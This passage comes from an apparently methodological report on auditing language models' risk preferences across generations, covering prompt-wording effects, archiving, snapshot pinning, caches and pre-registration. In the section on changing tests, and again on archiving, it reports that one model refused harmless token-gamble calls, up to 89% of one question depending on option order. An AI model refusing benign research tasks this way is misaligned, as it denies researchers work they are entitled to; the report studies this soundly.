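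Results for the smaller models changed less regularly. The certainty equivalent was 8.97 for the first nano model but 7.06 for GPT-5.4 nano. For the mini models, it rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in the next. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality. Someone who compared only the first nano model with GPT-5.4 nano would have concluded that models were becoming more risk averse.

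Each of these figures is an average over several ways of asking. The researchers varied the answer format and the order of the options, showed the eleven sure amounts together or one at a time, and asked for reasoning before the answer or for the answer alone. The older models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first. The gap between generations depends on the mix of these conditions, and an audit that always asked for reasoning would probably have found a smaller gap.

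The last increase in the series, from 9.29 to 9.49, is hard to interpret because GPT-5.1 may have switched slightly earlier in every condition, or a full token earlier in a fifth of the conditions and at the same point in the rest. The task also can't measure much further change, because its steps are a full token apart.

The newer models were also more stable, both when the researchers repeated a prompt and when they changed how they asked. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with a spread of 0.312 tokens that made it the least stable of the four recent models tested. Rewording the prompt moved its certainty equivalent by about 0.9 tokens, even after the researchers left out the most extreme fifth of the wordings. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not change under the same test.

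Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that models have become steadier and more neutral because they increasingly calculate the expected value and follow it. To check this, they had two other language models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value, along with a sample of choices that followed it. Most of the models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the choices that went against it, and rarely got it wrong. The older models more often let details of the scenario override it. Among choices that followed expected value, the share of replies in which the model ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

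This supports the explanation, although a model's written reasoning may not have produced its choice. GPT-4o fits the explanation less well than most models do, because it stated an expected value in only 52% of its deviating choices.

The trend doesn't extend to every developer. In a comparison of an older and a newer model from each of seven families on purely numerical gambles, the newer GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet models stayed close to risk-neutral whatever the size and spread of the gamble. Llama 4 was more cautious than Llama 3.3, and GLM-5.2 was the most cautious of all, although its certainty equivalent in the token task was 9.50.

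### More neutral or more human-like?

Bini and colleagues seem to report the opposite trend. They asked twelve models six preference questions, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility theory and as human-like if it violated the theory in the way most people do. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across four families, the newer large models gave significantly fewer rational and more human-like answers than their predecessors.

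| | Bini and colleagues | Mikaelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Twelve, released from 2022 to 2024 | Fifteen, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 |
| Task | Six questions about risk, ambiguity and delay | An even chance of 20 tokens against a sure amount |
| Standard of comparison | Expected utility theory and the majority of human subjects | Expected value |
| Trend | More human-like | Closer to risk neutral |

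The periods barely overlap. For OpenAI's models, Bini and colleagues compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and the token series begins with GPT-4. Models could have become more human-like up to GPT-4 and more neutral after it.

The two standards also measure different things. Expected utility theory allows a chooser to be risk averse as long as its choices are consistent. In the first study, a model counts as rational if it takes the certain option in both Kahneman and Tversky questions, the $1,000 one about gains and the $2,000 one about losses. A model with the same risk aversion would score well below neutrality in the token task.

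A model that chooses only by expected value causes a different problem. In both of those questions, the certain option and the gamble have the same expected value, so this model could give any combination of answers. It counts as rational if it takes the certain option both times, and as human-like if it takes the certain gain but gambles over the loss. The recent models that look risk neutral in the token task could therefore fall into either category, depending on how they break ties.

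The evidence for the human-like trend is also weaker than 100 answers per question suggests. For the four main models, all 100 answers fell into the same category in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question. Repeating the questions therefore added little information, and the comparison between generations depends mainly on four pairs of models and six questions.

The two studies don't contradict each other, but their results can't be combined into one series. Someone would have to ask the models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 the six questions to see whether the human-like answers persist.

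Even recent models are not risk neutral on every task. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk averse when choosing between portfolios. Their prompts state each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), so a risk-neutral chooser only has to pick the higher expected return. Difficulty calculating expected values therefore can't explain the caution. Financial wording might explain it, because an investment decision for a pension fund was the only realistic scenario that made GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro more cautious than the numbers alone did.

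The size of the stakes also affects the results. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million and stated those values in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share given up rose from 10% to 24%. An auditor who switched from the token task to large sums of money between two model generations could mistake this effect for a change in the models.

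### When the test changes along with the model

Researchers can't always repeat an old test on a new model, even with the same prompts, because some recent models always reason before they answer. Mikaelson and colleagues left built-in reasoning off in their series of fifteen models. For four recent models from different companies, they had to use each provider's default setting because several don't let users turn reasoning off. Researchers therefore can't simply add Claude Opus 5's result to the series of fifteen.

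No fixed correction would make results with and without written reasoning comparable, because reasoning can shift different models' preferences in opposite directions. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied choices between earlier and later payments. Written reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model favour immediate payments more strongly, but made an 8-billion-parameter model favour later payments more.

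A similar difficulty arises when a script leaves a setting unspecified. The provider's default for the new model may be a longer reasoning time or a different temperature, and the script will run without warning. Stating every setting helps only if the new model accepts them. Claude Opus 5, for instance, doesn't accept the temperature of 0.5 that Bini and colleagues used.

Refusals can prevent comparison between a model and its successor. Claude Opus 5 answered all 17,750 of its calls, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. It refused every call in which it had to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use. When asked how many decisions it should make without human review, it refused 89% of calls if the prompt described the gamble first and 1% if it described the sure option first.

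Analysing only the answered calls would make the problem worse. With equal numbers of calls in each order, 90% of the answers would come from prompts that put the sure option first, so a model that tended to favour the first option would look more cautious than it was.

A newer model may also have been trained on the questions. The pair about $1,000 and $2,000 appeared in a famous 1979 paper, along with the answers most people gave. Mikaelson and colleagues print their prompts in full, so later models could learn from those too. Neither study shows that this has affected the answers, but an auditor who sees a sudden change on well-known questions should check whether it also appears on new ones.

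### Running old and new models together

The best time to compare two generations of a model is the notice period before the older one is retired, when both are still available. The auditor should send each question to both models in the same session, alternating between them, with the same code and settings. Changes in the auditor's software then affect both sets of results, and a problem on the provider's servers is less likely to affect only one.

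If two models' certainty equivalents each have a standard error of 0.1 tokens, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.14 tokens. That is precise enough to measure a gap like the 1.92 tokens between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6. Researchers can run these two models side by side until OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

The same session also shows whether the old model still gives its archived answers. If it doesn't, its system has probably changed since the original audit, and the auditor should compare the new model with the old model's fresh answers.

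#### Questions that stay the same

Makers of school tests often repeat some questions from one year's exam in the next, so that they can tell a stronger class from an easier paper. An audit can use anchor items in the same way, which means keeping a fixed set of questions word for word in every round. (Mikaelson and colleagues use the term "anchor study" for something else, a set of bare numerical gambles that gives each model's baseline before they add a scenario.)

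The anchor items need to cover the switching points of both old and new models. The original amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, do this, but they can't distinguish models that all switch between 9 and 10. An auditor can keep these amounts and add more between 9 and 10. The original amounts then connect the new results to the old series, and the added ones can show differences that the old test missed.

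Keeping some anchor items unpublished also makes sense. If a new model's answers differ from the old model's only on the published items, training data is a likely explanation. This safeguard is incomplete because the auditor still has to send the unpublished items to the provider.

#### More than one wording

Comparing two models with only one prompt form can make them look more different than they are. Showing Claude Opus 5 all the sure amounts together instead of separately changed its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, about three quarters as large as the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6. Auditors should therefore use several prompt forms and test both models on each.

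Suppose an old model has certainty equivalents of 7.2, 7.8 and 8.1 under three wordings, and a new one has 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0 under the same wordings. The differences are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.8 with a standard error of 0.06. If each model had received its own random set of wordings and produced the same numbers, the standard error would be 0.39. Using the same wordings for both removes most of the variation unrelated to the change of model.

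#### A reference model

An auditor can also include one unchanged open-weight model in every round. If its answers change, something must have changed on the auditor's side, such as a prompt, a setting or the code that reads the replies.

The reference model needs to be sensitive to changes in the test. Qwen3-8B is easy to run, but it switches so sharply in the token task that a small change in the test might not alter any of its letters. Since its weights are public, the auditor can still detect the shift by recording the scores behind the letters. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which only runs without built-in reasoning, so that setting can't change by accident. It often chose payments that would arrive after a stated deadline, but a reference model doesn't have to make sensible choices to reveal a change in the test.

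If the reference model's results shift, it is safer to find the cause and repeat the round than to subtract the shift from the commercial models' results. Subtraction works only if the change in the test affected all the models equally, which the rewording experiments make doubtful.

### How errors build up along a chain

Sometimes a provider withdraws the oldest model before it releases the newest, so researchers can't run the two side by side. They can still compare them indirectly through models whose periods of availability overlap. For example, they can compare model A with model B, later compare B with model C, and add the two differences to estimate the difference between A and C.

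The errors add up too. If the links are independent, their variances add, so k links with a standard error of 0.2 tokens each give a total of

√(k × 0.2²) = 0.2 × √k

| Links | Standard error in tokens | 95% margin in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | ±0.39 |
| 2 | 0.28 | ±0.55 |
| 4 | 0.40 | ±0.78 |
| 9 | 0.60 | ±1.18 |

Four links would connect the five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. A change of 1.92 tokens would still be clearly detectable across the four links, but a change of 0.2 would not. Halving the error of each link would bring the total standard error back down to 0.2, but it would take four times as many answers.

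The formula assumes that auditors question model B again when they compare it with model C. If they reused B's old answers, B's sampling error would cancel out of the sum. But the calculation would then amount to subtracting A's old result from C's new one, so any change in the test between the two rounds would remain in the comparison. Questioning B again adds some random error but removes the effect of changes that affect B and C alike.

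Systematic errors grow faster than random ones. If each new model is a little more familiar with the questions, and this alone moves its certainty equivalent by 0.1 tokens, the error after four links is 0.4 tokens, and collecting more answers wouldn't reduce it.

The simplest remedy is to skip links where possible. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 can still answer in the same session, so researchers can compare them directly instead of through GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. They can also measure A against a reference model in the first round and E against the same reference model in the last. The comparison of A with E then has a standard error of 0.28, however many generations lie between them. As before, the result is reliable only if any change in the test affects the reference model and the others equally.

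### Separating preference from noise

Two models can have the same preference and still choose the risky option at different rates, because one answers more erratically. Random-utility estimation can measure preference and erratic answering separately. It treats each choice as the result of a fixed value for each option plus a random disturbance. Buchanan and Foster show that the usual rule for drawing a token fits this description exactly. The model's scores act as the values, and the temperature sets the size of the disturbance.

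For a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, a simple value function is

V = m − r × s²

where r measures risk aversion. If ΔV is the value of the risky portfolio minus that of the safe one, the probability of choosing the risky one is

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × ΔV))

The number c measures how consistently the model picks the option it values more. It rises if the model's scores depend more strongly on value and falls if the temperature rises.

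Buchanan and Foster give the example of choosing between a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Suppose r is 0.02 for both an old and a new model. The safer portfolio is then worth 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3 and the riskier one 12 − 0.02 × 400 = 4, so ΔV is 1. If c is 0.5 for the old model and 2 for the new one, the old model chooses the riskier portfolio 62% of the time and the new one 88% of the time. The two models are equally risk averse, but comparing only these shares would suggest that the new one is more willing to take risks.

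On a question where ΔV is −1, the share of risky choices would fall from 38% to 12%, and the new model would look more cautious. To tell whether it is more cautious, the auditor needs several questions in which return and risk vary independently. A logistic regression of the choices on the differences in m and s² gives two coefficients, c and −c × r. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives r, and the noise cancels out.

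The certainty equivalent has the same advantage because it is also a ratio of two coefficients. Auditors who already compare certainty equivalents on the same gamble gain little from also estimating r. Estimating r is more useful when two studies used different gambles, because their certainty equivalents can't be compared directly.

#### When the estimate can mislead

The value function has to fit the choices. In Mikaelson and colleagues' dollar gambles, the possible payoffs were always 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected value. The formula above implies that the share of expected value a chooser gives up to avoid such a gamble should grow a millionfold between $10 and $10 million. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share grew from about 5% to about 15%, so a value of r estimated from small gambles would predict its choices over large ones very badly. Mikaelson and colleagues chose not to fit a utility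 function, on the grounds that earlier studies don't support a single stable one for language models.

Buchanan and Foster, following the economists Apesteguia and Ballester, point out another defect in some standard functions. As risk aversion rises, the difference in value between two gambles can shrink towards zero. The formula then predicts almost random choices for an extremely cautious chooser, just as it does for one who is nearly indifferent, so the same choice share fits two very different levels of risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by requiring the difference in value to change linearly with r, as it does in the formula above.

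The estimate also assumes that c stays the same from question to question. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly inferior third portfolio could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, while the ranking remained fairly stable. Comparing rankings may therefore be more reliable than comparing estimated strengths. This applies even to open-weight models whose scores auditors can read directly, because different models' scores may be on different scales.

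If a model's choices are unanimous on every question, the data set no upper limit on c, and the auditor can find only a range for r, as with the certainty equivalent of a model that switches sharply.

#### Allowing for mistakes

A model can also make errors unrelated to how close the options are. If it picks a letter at random 20% of the time, it will take the sure amount in at most 90% of its answers, however large the amount. A newer model with the same preference but no such errors would reach 100%.

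*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates lapses together with preferences. The method also allows for a tendency to repeat earlier actions and a failure to plan more than one step ahead. The researchers applied it to three games in which a player's own payoff conflicts with the interests of others or the environment. Allowing for these errors improved predictions of choices not used in fitting. Estimates from one game also helped predict behaviour in the others, but estimates from 15 standard preference tests did not do so consistently.

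Abels and colleagues did not compare model generations, so their results don't show that such estimates are better for tracking change over time. But auditors can apply the same check to their own data by fitting the preference and noise parameters to a model's answers to some of the questions, then predicting its choices on the rest. If the predictions are poor for either model, a difference in the estimated parameters is weak evidence of a change in preference, and it is better to compare the choice shares on identical questions. The check requires only recorded answers, so it also works for a model that its provider has withdrawn.

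## What should be archived, and which model versions should be pinned?

Auditors should archive every request and reply in full, along with the code that turned replies into choices. They should request a dated snapshot where the provider offers one, and also run the audit on an open-weight model and keep a copy of that model. The archive matters most for closed models, because a snapshot name works only until the provider retires the model, and the serving stack can change before then.

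### What a reanalysis needs

The archive should contain the full text of each reply, not just the letter a script extracted from it. A script that takes the first capital A or B would read "A rational chooser takes option B" as a choice of A. If the archive holds only letters, nobody can discover the mistake. With the replies and the parsing code, another team can also try a different rule, as Himmelreich did when he counted refusals.

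The archive should also include refusals and failed calls. Some scripts resend a question until they get a valid letter, so an archive of only the final answers would look complete. With such a script, Claude Opus 5.5 would appear never to refuse, even though the question it refused 89% of the time would have taken about nine attempts per answer.

The archive should also include the time of each reply and the model name the API returned. If the auditor requested an alias, the name shows which snapshot produced the reply. The time lets later readers separate replies from before and after a known incident. For example, an auditor of Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could check whether its replies on 31 August, when the misrouting peaked, differed from the rest.

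All this takes up little space. The 550 calls of the token task, at about 2 kilobytes each, come to roughly a megabyte. Auditors have to remove the authorization token before publishing the requests, since anyone who found it could make calls at the auditors' expense.

### What a failed rerun needs

If a rerun disagrees with the original audit, researchers need evidence about the system as well as its answers. The original auditors can collect this evidence by sending a small, fixed set of change-detection prompts before, during and after the study. Ten replies to a one-letter prompt are enough to detect a change if the endpoint returns logprobs, and prompts with near-tied answers work on many endpoints that return only text.

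The set should also include some of the audit's own questions, which take more calls. An auditor needs about 125 answers from before a change and 125 from after it to have a 90% chance of noticing that the share of sure choices has moved from 50% to 70%.

A second team can then send the same prompts and compare the replies with the archived ones. If the replies differ, the system has probably changed, and the rerun is no longer a clean test of the original result. If the replies match but the choices between gambles differ, the cause is more likely to be chance or a change that affects only certain topics.

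Neither of the cheap methods works on OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for logprobs or a custom temperature, so an auditor can't track logprobs or adjust the temperature to make near-ties sensitive. The remaining option is to compare samples of ordinary answers. At the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ten answers to each of 25 prompts would cost about $4, assuming 100 tokens per prompt and 300 per answer, including reasoning.

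Some smaller models are easier to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use the temperature and logprob settings only with reasoning turned off, an option available in GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. An auditor who tests Luna with reasoning on could still send the detection prompts with it off, since both modes presumably use the same weights.

### The rise and fall of OpenAI's fingerprint

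OpenAI once offered a more direct way to notice changes. Its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed setting for repeatable sampling and a reply field called system_fingerprint, a code for the model's backend configuration. OpenAI promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" and warned that they might differ if the fingerprint did.

Users soon reported problems. In *System Fingerprint is different for the same seed and same model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described fingerprints that changed between calls in a single loop. OpenAI may have been running several configurations at once, so this wasn't necessarily a fault. An auditor could even have used the changes to compare the model's choices under each fingerprint. If one backend returned the sure payment 50% of the time and another 30% in the same session, the difference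 would probably come from the backend. But in *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, another developer got no fingerprint at all.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page now marks the seed setting and the fingerprint as deprecated, and its example reply contains no fingerprint. A user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* could not find a seed setting in the newer Responses API. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, still documented both features in December 2025.

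Auditors should save the fingerprint if they receive one, but shouldn't design a study that depends on it. An unchanged fingerprint is weak evidence that the system is unchanged, because OpenAI doesn't specify which system changes would alter the fingerprint.

Response times are a crude substitute. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that changes to its serving software had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster. An auditor who had recorded each reply's token count and response time might have noticed the change, although speed also varies with traffic.

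### An example record

The record below is an invented example of one call in the token task, with a sure payment of 8 tokens. The auditor sends the question to a GPT-4.1 snapshot through OpenAI's Chat Completions API. Fields whose names contain underscores or are in lower case are OpenAI's, and the auditor's script adds the others.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Sure amount 8, sure option listed as A, repeat 17 of 50 | Groups answers for analysis |
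| Request | All messages and settings, including temperature 1 and top_logprobs 5 | Lets others send the same call |
| Endpoint | OpenAI's own API, Chat Completions | Distinguishes it from other hosts of the same snapshot |
| Sent and received | 7 December 2026, 14:03:11.2 and 14:03:11.9 UTC | Gives the order and speed of calls |
| Attempt | First, no error | Reveals retries |
| id | chatcmpl-7Qx… | Identifies the call in a query to OpenAI |
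| created | 1796652191 | OpenAI's own time, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| model | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Shows which snapshot answered |
| content | A | Holds the reply to be parsed |
| refusal | Empty | Holds the text if the model refuses |
| finish_reason | stop | Shows whether a filter removed text |
| logprobs | A −0.48, B −0.97 | Gives the score gap, here 0.49 |
| usage | 141 prompt tokens, 1 answer token, 0 reasoning tokens | Helps reveal changes in input or reasoning |
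| service_tier | default | Shows the processing mode |
| system_fingerprint | Missing | Records that OpenAI returned none |
| Parsed choice | Sure payment, parser version 1.3 | Connects the reply to the published result |

OpenAI sets the finish_reason field to "content_filter" when its filters have removed part of a reply. This field could have shown whether a filter had cut any of the replies Himmelreich received to the trolley question.

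The prompt token count should stay the same whenever the auditor sends identical text to the same snapshot. A change would suggest that OpenAI had altered how it formats or tokenizes the input, though an unchanged number doesn't rule out hidden instructions that OpenAI leaves out of the count.

OpenAI's API can report a logprob of −9999 for a token outside the 20 most likely. This value is a code for "very unlikely", and including it as a number would ruin any average.

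### What pinning fixes

Pinning a model means requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias, so an audit keeps using the same version when the provider points the alias to a new one. In January 2026, OpenAI pointed the alias of a small voice model, gpt-realtime-mini, to its December snapshot. Developers who needed the October version could still request it by its dated name.

Pinning a model name doesn't keep the serving stack constant. When OpenAI sped up GPT-5.2, it said the weights were unchanged. New numerical code can still flip near-tied answers, though nothing in the announcement suggests that the model's average choices changed. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept the same model names, and advised developers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations. The fix probably didn't affect answers about gambles described in words,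 but an audit that showed payoffs in a chart could have given different results before and after it.

OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version of a model, but the only one it lists for GPT-6 Astra is gpt-6-astra, so auditors have no dated name to request. They should treat the collection dates as part of the model's name and use detection prompts to check whether the system stayed the same.

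If several snapshots are available, the one with the latest expected shutdown date leaves the most time for reruns. The auditor should also explicitly set every option that has a default. GPT-5 defaults to medium reasoning effort, while GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning. The service tier determines how OpenAI processes a request. If the request doesn't specify a tier, OpenAI uses the customer's project settings, so two teams could send the same request and have it processed differently.

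Sometimes the alias is the right thing to test. An audit of the advice that ChatGPT users currently get would have to follow chat-latest, which OpenAI updated five times between its release on 5 May 2026 and 24 November, about every six weeks. The ChatGPT website is harder to audit because ChatGPT-5 itself selects which underlying model handles a request (Sampaio, 2025, *The invisible orchestrator*). An auditor who follows an alias can also query a pinned snapshot in every session. If only the alias's answers change, the new version is the likely reason.

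### How to freeze an open-weight model

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but the weights alone don't determine its answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists seven things that shape a model's behaviour. Four concern training, including the data and the random numbers used. Hatta includes them so that outsiders can rebuild a model from scratch and check that they get the same one. An auditor needs only the other three, which are the finished weights, the software and the hardware.

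The first step is to save the model files and publish their hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing any part of the file almost certainly produces a different string. A link to the download page isn't enough, since the developer may replace or delete the files. Qwen3-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is easy to store.

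The auditor also has to save the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the chat template, which adds the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Some templates insert a default instruction or the current date, so the same question can become a different prompt on another day. The safest record is the exact sequence of token IDs the model received.

The auditor should also record the version of the inference software, its settings, and the numerical precision, including any quantization. A container image, which packages a program with its libraries, captures most of this in one file. It doesn't capture the hardware, so the auditor should note the type and number of GPUs and the driver version. The record should include the batch settings, the seeds, and whether the kernels were batch-invariant.

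A second team that wants to get about the same choice shares needs the same weights, prompts, sampling settings and precision, but it can usually use a different GPU. To get the same answer letter on every call, it should also match the hardware, software and seeds, and use batch-invariant kernels.

The original auditors can help a second team check its setup by publishing the logprobs for about 20 of their questions. Before starting, the second team runs those questions and compares the results. Differences no larger than those between the original team's own runs are harmless, but larger ones suggest a mistake, such as a missing default instruction.

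Calling the same model through a hosting company keeps none of this constant, because the host chooses the precision and the software. Chauvin and colleagues monitored endpoints for open-weight models and found that they changed about once a year on average.

### Replaying stored answers

A response cache saves each answer with the request that produced it. When a script sends the same request again, the software returns the saved answer instead of calling the model. EDSL, Expected Parrot's open-source package for running surveys on language models, includes such a cache. If the auditors share their cache, another team can run the original script from start to finish at no cost, even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

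The cache has to treat repeated questions as separate requests. If it looked up answers by the prompt and settings alone, an auditor who asked a question 50 times would get one fresh answer and 49 copies. A model that was almost indifferent would then seem to have a firm preference.

A cache only contains replies to requests that were already made. If a researcher changes even one word of a prompt, the software has to call the model, which fails if the provider has retired it. Running the old script from a cache only reanalyzes the saved replies, although it can look like a rerun. A researcher who forgot to turn the cache off would find perfect agreement with the original study and might report that the model hadn't changed. Checking the original timestamps on the replies would reveal the error.

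OpenAI's prompt caching makes later requests cheaper by storing the processing of a prompt's opening section, but the model still generates a new answer each time.

### Should researchers study closed models at all?

McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* that psychologists should prioritize open models and standardize how they report their methods. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) provides a list for such reporting. The political scientists Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also recommend open models, with the version stored locally. Sampaio goes further and describes replication with services like ChatGPT as impossible in principle.

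The case for using open models is strongest where a model is only a tool, for example to sort survey answers by topic. A researcher who needs accurate labels can switch to an open model that labels equally well. But an auditor who wants to know how GPT-5.6 Sol handles risk has to test that model, because an open model may behave differently, as the open-weight GLM-5.2 did in Mikaelson and colleagues' numerical gambles. Closed models therefore still need auditing if people delegate financial decisions to them.

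The critics can reply that a product's popularity doesn't make results about it more reliable. If nobody can repeat the measurement, readers have to trust a single round of data collection. This is a serious objection to audits that publish only summary figures. It is weaker when the archive is complete, since others can then check everything except whether the model would answer the same way again.

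Sampaio's claim is too strong for dated snapshots, which outsiders can query until the provider retires them. But access to a snapshot isn't enough to explain why a result changed, since Himmelreich couldn't determine why his rerun of the trolley question gave a different result.

For important findings, Sampaio recommends auditing the closed model and running the same tasks on a frozen open one, and argues that a result is less likely to be a quirk of one model if it also appears in others. This reasoning suits claims about language models in general, but an auditor may want to measure the quirks of one model. Qwen3-8B's certainty equivalent, for example, is no evidence for or against the figure for Claude Opus 5.

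The open model is still worth including because another team can use it to check the auditor's work years later. If a rerun reproduces the open model's old results but not the closed model's, the shared code probably isn't at fault. That leaves chance, a change by the provider, or a fault in the code that calls the closed model.

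## What should be pre-registered and reported?

Auditors should pre-register the model snapshot, settings, prompts, rules for refusals, number of calls and session dates, which means committing to them publicly before collecting the answers they intend to publish. Afterwards, they should report the results for every prompt and every session. An archive can't replace pre-registration, because it contains only the calls the auditor chose to include.

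### Ten wordings, one published result

Suppose a model's certainty equivalent averages 9.7 tokens across many wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between wordings. An auditor who tries ten wordings and publishes the lowest result will report about 9.2 on average. This makes the model look risk averse, although its average of 9.7 is within the range a risk-neutral chooser can produce. A script can run ten versions of the token task in an afternoon, using 5,500 short calls.

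This can happen even when the auditor is honest. It is natural to suspect a wording that gives a strange result and change it, but auditors rarely give the same scrutiny to a wording that gives the expected result.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) explains why experiments on language models are especially prone to false positives. Experiments with people also leave researchers many choices, but each new version takes time and money. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. In an experiment on a language model, researchers can vary the prompt, the model, the temperature, the number of retries and the rule for reading answers, and each new version takes seconds and costs pennies. If a researcher tries 20 independent versions and none has a real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be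 statistically significant at the 5% level.

A reanalysis wouldn't expose the problem, since the published number does follow from the archived answers. A rerun might not either. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that repeating the chosen configuration on the same model may well produce similar output. The wording does have that effect on that model, and only testing other wordings or other models would show how unusual that effect is.

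Readers often can't tell how many versions a researcher tried. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) cites Morris's list of common omissions, which includes the number and history of unsuccessful prompts. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that only four papers in its corpus explained how the researchers turned free text into a number or category. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments on models. Only four reported the share of invalid answers, and one didn't state the temperature.

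### How far such choices can move a result

To measure this freedom, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. It covered 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question, anchor distance, anchor presentation and outlier treatment. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could even have found three models from different families that agreed.

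The simulation shows that the result from one combination is weak evidence about the rest. It doesn't show how far arbitrary choices alone can move a result, because some of that range is probably genuine. A distant anchor may really work differently from a close one.

Wang and colleagues gave four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama and Qwen) four economic games involving five kinds of decision about sharing, cooperation and risk. In the standard version, a model could name any amount. When they offered a list of 21 options instead, the average decision changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons. Assigning the model a persona, such as an economist or an elderly person, did so in 100 of 280 comparisons.

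They also gave the models 25 budget tasks and scored the consistency of their choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means a single set of preferences could explain every choice. Personas had no significant effect on this score. Putting all 25 tasks in one prompt lowered Qwen's score on the risk tasks from 0.98 to 0.74, but the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek stayed at or near 1.

Counting statistically significant changes can exaggerate their importance. The single-prompt format changed the score significantly in six of eight comparisons, but one of these was DeepSeek's rise from 0.999 to 1.000. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even a trivial shift is significant. The size of a shift, in tokens or percentage points, is more informative for an audit.

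### What to fix in advance

Vaccaro proposes a template for pre-registering such experiments. It includes the exact model version, the settings, the full prompts, the statistical tests and the treatment of refused or malformed answers. It also has researchers separate analyses that test hypotheses from those that look for new ones. Thomas and colleagues fit similar entries into the short form used by AsPredicted, a website that stores dated research plans.

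The table below applies these ideas to an invented audit of GPT-4.1. The session dates and the rules for a change of system are additions to the two templates.

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Main question | Is the model risk averse in the 20-token gamble? Yes, if the whole 95% interval for its certainty equivalent is below 9.5 |
| Model | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on OpenAI's own API |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no system message, a separate conversation for each question |
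| Prompts | Four wordings, each with the options in both orders, full text attached |
| Calls | Two per session for each of 88 cells (8 prompt forms × 11 sure amounts), or 1,760 over ten sessions |
| Sessions | Mondays and Thursdays from 7 December 2026 to 7 January 2027 |
| Invalid answers | Resend only after a network error; keep refusals and unreadable replies as separate categories |
| Estimate | Average certainty equivalent over the eight prompt forms, with an interval from resampling whole sessions |
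| Change of system | Complete all sessions, but report those before and after the change separately |
| Early retirement | Report the completed sessions and don't substitute another model |
| Piloting | Twelve wordings tried on GPT-4.1 in November, results attached |

The threshold of 9.5 allows for a risk-neutral model that takes the sure payment on a tie. The last session falls a week before OpenAI's planned shutdown of GPT-4.1, which leaves some time to make up for an outage. The auditor should also specify what counts as a change, such as an alarm from the detection prompts or a different model name in the replies. Otherwise they could declare a change whenever a session gave an inconvenient result.

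Refusals need a counting rule for the same reason. Suppose a model takes the sure payment in 24 of 50 calls, gambles in 16 and refuses in 10. It chose the sure payment in 60% of the calls it answered. Counting every refusal as a gamble gives 48%, and counting every refusal as a sure choice gives 68%. An auditor who registers all three calculations can't later pick the most convenient one, and readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the refusals.

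The piloting entry matters because auditors have to try out prompts before they can register them. Vaccaro notes that a researcher who tested fifteen versions hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but may have kept the one that gave the expected pattern. An auditor can address this by registering all twelve piloted wordings, running them all and publishing every result. Low costs make this practical with models, whereas testing every reasonable version of an experiment on people is usually too expensive.

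### When the model already exists

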